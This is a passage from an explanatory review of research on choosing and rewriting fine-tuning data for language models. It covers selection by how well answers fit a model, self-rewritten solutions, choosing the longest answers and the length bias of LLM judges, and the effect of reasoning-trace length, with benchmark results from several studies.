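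Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5% on the tests after training on its best-fitting solutions. It averaged 38.8% with solutions from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest model that contributed any, and 31.7% with three times as many solutions chosen at random. The gap between the best-fitting solutions and the 405B model's was wider for Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 56.7% with the former and 42.9% with the latter.

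In another test, Qwen2.5-72B wrote all the candidates, so their style was presumably fairly consistent already. Selecting the best-fitting of ten answers still raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate to 28.1%, from 25.8% with an existing dataset of Qwen2.5-72B's answers. But probable answers may also be clearer or simpler, which could help any model. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by training Mistral on the answers selected for Llama, and Llama on those selected for Mistral. If fit is the reason, each model should do best with its own selection.

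In the SCAR experiments, choosing the examples with the lowest surprisal worked less well than SCAR's ranking. This may not contradict GRAPE, which keeps every question and chooses only among the answers to each one. The lowest-surprisal method compared answers to different questions, so it probably favoured questions with predictable answers.

Answers that fit a model more closely don't always train it better. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on solutions from an already fine-tuned copy of the same model, which should fit best, and got worse results than with the original dataset. Mistral-7B's average fell from 32.7% to 28.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 36.8% to 29.4%. The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the solutions.

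### Letting the model retell an expert's solution

A model can also rewrite expert answers for its own training, which makes them fit the model better without bringing in a stronger model's knowledge. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, did this with about 48,000 maths problems. The model first tried each problem ten times. If any attempts were correct, the team kept one of them. If none were, the model read the expert's solution and tried again in its own words. The expert's solution went into the training data only if these attempts also failed.

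Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.23% accuracy on five maths benchmarks after training on the expert solutions and 30.33% after training on the new dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averages were 11.39% and 19.14%. The Llama model had scored 15.41% before any of this training, so training on the expert solutions as written had made it worse.

Most of the new solutions were the model's own successful attempts, not rewrites. In a separate test, the team replaced expert solutions only where the Qwen model had retold them, using the retold versions instead. With a training method that gives more weight to tokens the model already finds probable, this raised accuracy from 36.61% to 38.36%. Retelling therefore seems to help by itself, though much less than the headline gains would imply. The results also show that a model's own solutions can be good training data, at least when a program has checked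 them and expert solutions remain for the hardest problems.

### When rewriting costs accuracy or variety

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, found that rewriting expert answers with a fixed prompt can discard part of what they teach. They fine-tuned aligned models on maths solutions and tested them on maths and general subjects. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

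| Training solutions | Maths | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.90 | 45.21 |
| Expert | 21.81 | 37.26 |
| Rewritten with a fixed prompt | 19.84 | 40.32 |
| Rewritten by a trained rewriter | 21.12 | 43.17 |

Training on expert solutions produced the largest gain in maths but also the most forgetting elsewhere. Rewriting the solutions with the fixed prompt reduced the forgetting but lost about two thirds of the maths gain. The loss was larger in medicine, where the model scored 64.78% on exam questions after training on the original answers and 58.45% after training on fixed-prompt rewrites.

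Only 66% of this model's fixed-prompt maths rewrites passed a check of the final answer and the reasoning. The team replaced the rest with the expert solutions, so the results would probably have been worse without the check.

Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a better rewriter, with the reward

reward = g · (1 + λ₁ · fit + λ₂ · variety)

where g is 1 if the rewrite passes the check and 0 if it fails, and the two λ values set the weight of the other terms. Fit is based on how probable the rewrite is when the original model sees only the question. Variety measures how much a rewrite adds to the range of meanings among the correct rewrites of the same solution.

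Removing the fit reward lowered the general score from 43.17 to 39.37, and removing the variety reward lowered the maths score from 21.12 to 20.18. The drop in the general score is good evidence that fit helps a model keep its existing abilities, since the expert solutions and the rest of the method stayed the same. A fixed template that makes every answer look alike could therefore hurt performance, even if it makes the dataset more consistent.

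In the web-page experiments, rewriting slightly reduced the number of different three-word sequences in the answers, but they were still far more varied than the answers in existing datasets written by chat models. Rewriting also lowered a 7B model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 60.6% to 56.8%, while its score on a broad knowledge test rose by one point.

Fine-tuning can make a model's output less varied even without rewriting the training answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that one reasoning model kept 36% of its base version's diversity on GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning. The timing and size of such losses varied with the composition of the training data, but the study didn't compare original answers with rewritten ones.

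## Choosing the longest answers as training data

Selecting long, detailed training answers from an existing dataset is easier than rewriting thousands of answers with a second model, which can introduce errors. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues report that training on 1,000 examples chosen only for the length of their answers could give better results than training on datasets selected for quality. Most of the evidence comes from LLM judges, which may be biased toward long answers. Some of the gain also appears in tests that don't use a judge, but the advantage over LIMA mostly disappears.

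### Sorting a dataset by length

The method is to count the tokens in every answer, keep the 1,000 examples with the longest answers and fine-tune a base model on them. Zhao and colleagues applied it to Alpaca and to Evol-Instruct, which has 70,000 examples. The selection doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct.

Zhao and colleagues compared the result with LIMA, the full dataset and AlpaGasus. To make AlpaGasus, its developers had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade every Alpaca example from 1 to 5, then kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. For most comparisons, Zhao and colleagues used only the 1,000 highest-graded examples, to match the size of the other small datasets.

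GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 1,030 instructions from five test sets. With Llama-2-7B, the model trained on the longest Alpaca answers won 46.3% of its comparisons with the LIMA model and lost 28.3%. It also beat the AlpaGasus model and the model trained on all 52,000 examples. The comparison with the full-dataset model wasn't entirely even, because its training examples were limited to 512 tokens, while the limit for the models trained on 1,000 examples was 2,048.

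GPT-3.5 Turbo had given most of the 1,000 longest answers a score of only 3.5, and hardly any were among AlpaGasus's top 1,000. A high score evidently doesn't make an answer good training data. A one-line answer to a simple question can deserve the top score and still teach a model little about writing a detailed explanation.

The lead over LIMA was much less clear on AlpacaEval. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, without length control, and each model's average answer length in characters.

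| Base model | LIMA | AlpaGasus, top 1,000 | Longest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.74% (1,360) | 2.69% (745) | 3.16% (1,810) |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.64% (1,097) | 4.87% (540) | 4.80% (1,104) |
| Mistral-7B | 6.76% (1,197) | 4.91% (502) | 7.13% (937) |

Llama-2-13B did worse when trained on the longest answers than on LIMA, and slightly worse than on AlpaGasus. Llama-2-7B scored about the same on MT-Bench with the longest answers (3.96) as with LIMA (3.95).

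### Did the judge only reward length?

Zhao and colleagues argue that answer length doesn't explain why GPT-4 preferred the longest-answer model. LIMA's training answers are more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca answers, but on the five test sets the two Llama-2-7B models wrote answers of similar length. On AlpacaEval, however, the longest-answer model wrote a third more than the LIMA model, so length may well have contributed to its small lead there. The Mistral-7B result is better evidence for their case, because the longest-answer model beat the LIMA model with shorter answers. With Llama-2-13B, the two models wrote answers of almost equal length, and the LIMA model won.

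One published example shows what GPT-4 may have scored highly. Asked to plan a five-day holiday in Switzerland, the Llama-2-7B model trained on LIMA listed the same restaurants repeatedly and ran out of space before the fifth day. The model trained on the longest answers planned all five days in readable prose. It also recommended a "famous Meierihne cheese", which doesn't exist, and a judge may not notice such inventions.

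A second judge, Google's PaLM-2, also preferred the longest-answer model. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of GPT-4, but both judges could easily be biased toward longer answers.

The human comparison avoids that problem. Zhao and colleagues told raters to ignore length and engaging tone, and collected 425 choices on 100 instructions. The longest-answer model won 71.0% of them. But the raters compared it with the model trained on all of Alpaca, not the one trained on LIMA, so the human result doesn't confirm the most surprising claim. The full-Alpaca model also writes very short answers, about a third as long as the longest-answer model's on AlpacaEval.

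Raters can't easily ignore length when the extra words contain information. In a sample question from the study, the user wants a slide introducing Cantonese. The longer answer explains where people speak the language and how many speakers it has, while the shorter one describes a title, a map and a blue background. A rater who ignores length could still reasonably choose the longer answer for its facts.

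Next, the team made answer lengths more similar by preventing the Llama-2-7B models trained on full Alpaca and AlpaGasus from ending an answer before 150 tokens. Both judges still preferred the model trained on the longest answers. This is a weak test, since a model that has finished its answer but can't stop will probably ramble.

With Mistral-7B, they controlled length through the prompt instead. They asked the full-Alpaca model for a set number of paragraphs, which raised its average answer to 197 tokens, against 184 for the longest-answer model. In the comparison with AlpaGasus, they also told the longest-answer model to use as few words as possible, which brought its average to 158 tokens, against 143 for AlpaGasus. The longest-answer model won both comparisons with both judges. These are the most convincing length tests, though they again leave out LIMA.

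Two further checks show that longer answers don't always score higher. Doubling the maximum answer length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens made the Llama-2-7B model's answers 27% longer on average, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 3.16% to 3.11%. The change only affects answers that had reached the old limit, and many of those were probably repetitive. After the early stage of fine-tuning, one model's win rate kept rising while its answers became shorter. That model was trained on refined versions of the longest answers, so the pattern may not hold for models trained on the originals.

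Multiple-choice tests can be scored without a judge. Fine-tuning on the longest answers or on AlpaGasus raised Llama-2-7B's average score by about one point, while fine-tuning on LIMA raised it by nearly three. Zhao and colleagues excluded one test from these averages because some of its questions also appear in LIMA. The longest answers therefore didn't damage the model's knowledge or reasoning, but LIMA improved both more, even though GPT-4 ranked the model trained on the longest answers above the one trained on LIMA.

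Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, report the length-controlled win rates that the original study lacks. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 5,000 examples from Evol-Instruct. Training on the longest answers gave a raw win rate of 5.86%, ahead of the 4.91% for Repr Filter, a method that adds an example only if it differs enough from those already chosen. With length control, the longest answers fell behind, with 7.04% against 9.55% for Repr Filter. In this comparison, the judge's preference for long answers seems to explain the whole of their raw lead.

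On IF-Eval, which also needs no judge, Llama-2-13B followed every instruction in 19.41% of prompts after training on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers, compared with 36.23% after training on all of Alpaca. A model that has seen only long answers may, for example, struggle to keep to a word limit.

### A parallel study and its human checks

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tried the same selection rule with Llama-2-7B and used the same training settings for every dataset. GPT-4 again judged the answers, and a win counted only if it preferred the same answer in both presentation orders. The model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers beat the one trained on the full dataset by 68% to 20%. It also beat models trained on 1,000 examples selected for quality, by 63% to 20%, and on 1,000 with varied instructions, by 70% to 15%.

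The rule worked less well on Evol-Instruct, where training on the 1,000 longest answers gave worse results than training on the full dataset. Shen had to select the 4,200 longest, or 6% of the data, to do better. Zhao and colleagues had found that 1,000 were enough. The findings may differ because Zhao and colleagues went through the small datasets 15 times and the full ones only three.

Shen also checked whether GPT-4's preference for detail was justified. On one test set, the longest-answer model beat the full-Alpaca model 151 times, tied 36 times and lost 65 times. In 33 of 50 sampled wins, both answers met the request about equally well and the winner's extra detail made it more helpful. In four others, the worse answer won because it was more detailed. If the same share, 8%, of all the wins were mistakes, the longest-answer model would still have about 139 good wins against 65 losses.

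The check is limited because it covers only wins and because the human annotator had read GPT-4's explanations before deciding whether to agree. Crowd workers who saw the answers without explanations might have agreed with GPT-4 less often. Shen acknowledges that the evaluation relies heavily on GPT-4.

Shen then removed "level of details" from the judging criteria and told GPT-4 not to let length influence its verdicts. The new verdicts agreed with the original ones 94.17% of the time. This could mean that GPT-4 had no length bias, or that an instruction isn't enough to correct such a bias.

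The benchmark results are more reassuring because the seven tests have definite answers, so a judge's taste can't have produced the scores. The longest-answer model averaged 49.90, ahead of the untuned base model (47.37) and the models trained on high-quality examples (48.11), random examples (47.90) and full Alpaca (46.19). Nearly half of its lead over the model trained on high-quality examples comes from one collection of reasoning tasks, BBH. The scores still suggest that long answers are better training data than most of Alpaca, though Shen didn't compare them with LIMA either.

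### Why long answers might teach more

Training on long answers works partly because they contain more tokens to learn from. Fine-tuning adjusts the model at every token of an answer, so 1,000 answers of 500 tokens provide ten times as many training signals as 1,000 answers of 50 tokens. But LIMA's answers contain over twice as many tokens as the longest Alpaca answers, and the model trained on the Alpaca answers still did better in GPT-4's evaluation. Zhao and colleagues accept that length alone isn't sufficient.

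They also suggest that long answers are harder to memorise, which forces the model to learn how such answers work. They measured the training loss (how badly the model predicts its training answers) as a share of its starting value, and found that it fell more slowly with the longest answers than with randomly chosen or short ones. This fits their explanation, but a dataset full of random errors would also be hard to fit, so a slow fall doesn't show what the model is learning.

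Long answers may have richer content. Yang and colleagues tested this by counting the features that each text activates in a model, using a sparse autoencoder. In texts from Alpaca, the number of active features correlated strongly with length (r = 0.92). But almost any text activates more features as it gets longer, just as it uses more different words. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the extra content in long answers is useful for training.

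If variety of content is what matters, selecting for it directly should work better than selecting for length. Yang and colleagues kept an example only if it activated a feature that no previously chosen example had. With 1,000 Alpaca examples, this raised Llama-2-13B's IF-Eval score to 26.80%, compared with 19.41% for the longest answers. With 5,000 Evol-Instruct examples, the scores were 31.98% and 27.54% respectively. But with Llama-2-7B and 1,000 examples, the longest answers did slightly better, at 20.33% compared with 18.85%.

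The feature-based method also relies on length, because it considers the examples with the longest instructions first. That ordering can work well by itself. Llama-2-13B scored 30.31% when trained on the 3,000 Alpaca examples with the longest instructions, slightly more than the 29.76% it scored with the feature-based method.

Choosing the longest answers also changes the mix of tasks in the training data. Shen found that "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" were the main verbs in 70% of the instructions selected from Alpaca. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would have to train on long and short answers to the same questions.

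Finally, the rule avoids short answers, which seem to be very poor training data. Alpaca is known to contain empty answers, and a length filter removes all of them. Zhao and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on the longest 1,000, the shortest 1,000 or 1,000 random examples from three datasets, using PaLM-2 to judge the direct comparisons.

| Dataset | Longest against random, wins and losses | MT-Bench, shortest | MT-Bench, random | MT-Bench, longest |
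|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 72.1% and 9.9% | 1.78 | 3.74 | 3.96 |
| Evol-Instruct | 39.7% and 31.2% | 2.34 | 4.03 | 4.27 |
| Open-Hermes | 84.3% and 5.3% | 1.46 | 4.06 | 4.18 |

On MT-Bench, training on random answers instead of the shortest ones raised scores by about two points, while switching from random answers to the longest added only 0.1 to 0.2. In direct comparisons, the second gain looks much larger for Alpaca and Open-Hermes, but for Evol-Instruct the longest answers had only a modest lead over random ones. Zhao and colleagues think Evol-Instruct is better to begin with, which would leave less for any filter to remove.

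Keeping the selection varied helped a little too. Open-Hermes combines data from several sources, and taking the longest answers from each source in proportion raised the MT-Bench score from 4.18 to 4.31.

### Length in reasoning traces

Much of the recent work on long training answers concerns reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. A trace can run to thousands of tokens and often includes checks, changes of plan and abandoned attempts. Its length depends mostly on how much work the model did, whereas a restyled chat answer is long because it explains more to the reader.

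The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that accuracy first rises with trace length and then falls, although the common view is that longer traces make better training data. In that evidence, the best length is greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models.

Training on longer answers can produce large gains. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on a big, mixed collection of problems and solutions, and then on only those with answers longer than 4,096 tokens.

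| Test area | Full collection | Answers over 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 28.38 | 60.95 |
| Science | 35.22 | 47.29 |
| Code | 10.16 | 22.54 |
| Following instructions | 57.61 | 39.87 |

The maths score more than doubled, but the model became much worse at following instructions. The filter probably removed most of the ordinary requests along with the easy problems, so the change in subject matter may partly explain both effects. Doubling the amount of unfiltered data left the average almost unchanged and lowered the maths score by about five points.

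In other experiments, length had a smaller effect. Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on traces written by DeepSeek-R1. To favour long traces without excluding short ones, they kept a trace of l tokens with probability

p = (l / 5,000)^2.5

so a trace of 2,500 tokens had an 18% chance and one of 1,000 tokens a 2% chance. With 10,000 examples, the model averaged 47.5 on four tests of maths, science and general knowledge, compared with 46.4 for random traces. Using 100,000 random traces gave 50.3, so more data helped more than longer data.

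Li and colleagues found two other rules that worked about as well. One selected problems on which DeepSeek-R1 and a model without long reasoning disagreed, and averaged 47.6. The other favoured traces with varied reasoning strategies, such as checking a result or going back a step, and averaged 47.3. The traces chosen for variety were about as long as random ones, so length can't explain their advantage.

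However, longer traces can be worse training data than shorter ones for the same problems. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, had DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solve about 500,000 maths problems and kept only correct solutions. DeepSeek-R1's traces were longer, but all four base models did better after training on the gpt-oss ones. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.5% with the shorter traces and 29.5% with the longer ones. For the other three models, the gap was about five points.

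The team attributes the difference to branching, or how often a trace switches to a new approach. A third of the steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces proposed a new approach, compared with 22.5% in the gpt-oss traces, which more often continued the current line of argument. The trained models branched in the same way and sometimes returned to ideas that had already failed. When the team removed the 10% of DeepSeek-R1 traces with the highest share of words like "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", Qwen2.5-7B's average rose by up to 3.6 points.

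Removing the longest 20% of the traces had the opposite effect, lowering the averages by 2.9 to 6.5 points. This is probably because hard problems need long solutions, so cutting the longest traces removes the most useful examples. Among traces for the same problem, however, the extra length may be mostly digression. Sorting a whole dataset by length, as Zhao and colleagues did, mixes these two kinds of long trace.

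The shorter traces taught the models more and were also harder to fit, which counts against the idea that long answers teach more because they are hard to fit. Training loss settled at about 0.2 to 0.3 on the longer traces and about 0.6 on the shorter ones. The longer traces contained a higher proportion of routine tokens, such as the steps of a simple sum, which the model could already predict almost perfectly.

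Length can also distort selection by average probability, the measure of fit that GRAPE uses. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that this measure favours reasoning traces with long steps. The first token of a step is hard to predict because the reasoning could go in many directions, but it lowers the average less in a long step, which has more tokens that are easy to predict.

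For example, the eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered" has an average log probability of −2.15. A 67-token step that also begins with "But again" averages −0.41, even though its first token is nearly as improbable. A trace divided into fewer, longer steps therefore appears to fit better even when its reasoning is no better. The total length of the trace had a much weaker effect.

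Wang and colleagues tried leaving the first tokens out of the average and, separately, subtracting their effect with a regression. These corrections raised accuracy by about 6 and 9 percentage points respectively, on average, over the best earlier method. Most of that gain seems to come from no longer favouring long steps rather than better fit. On a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.66% after training on the traces with the highest uncorrected probability. It scored 31.66% after training on those with the highest corrected scores and 29.16% on those with the lowest. The earlier GRAPE experiments also used step-by-step solutions, so some of the benefit attributed to fit, or some of what the experiments missed, may have depended on how the solutions were divided into steps.
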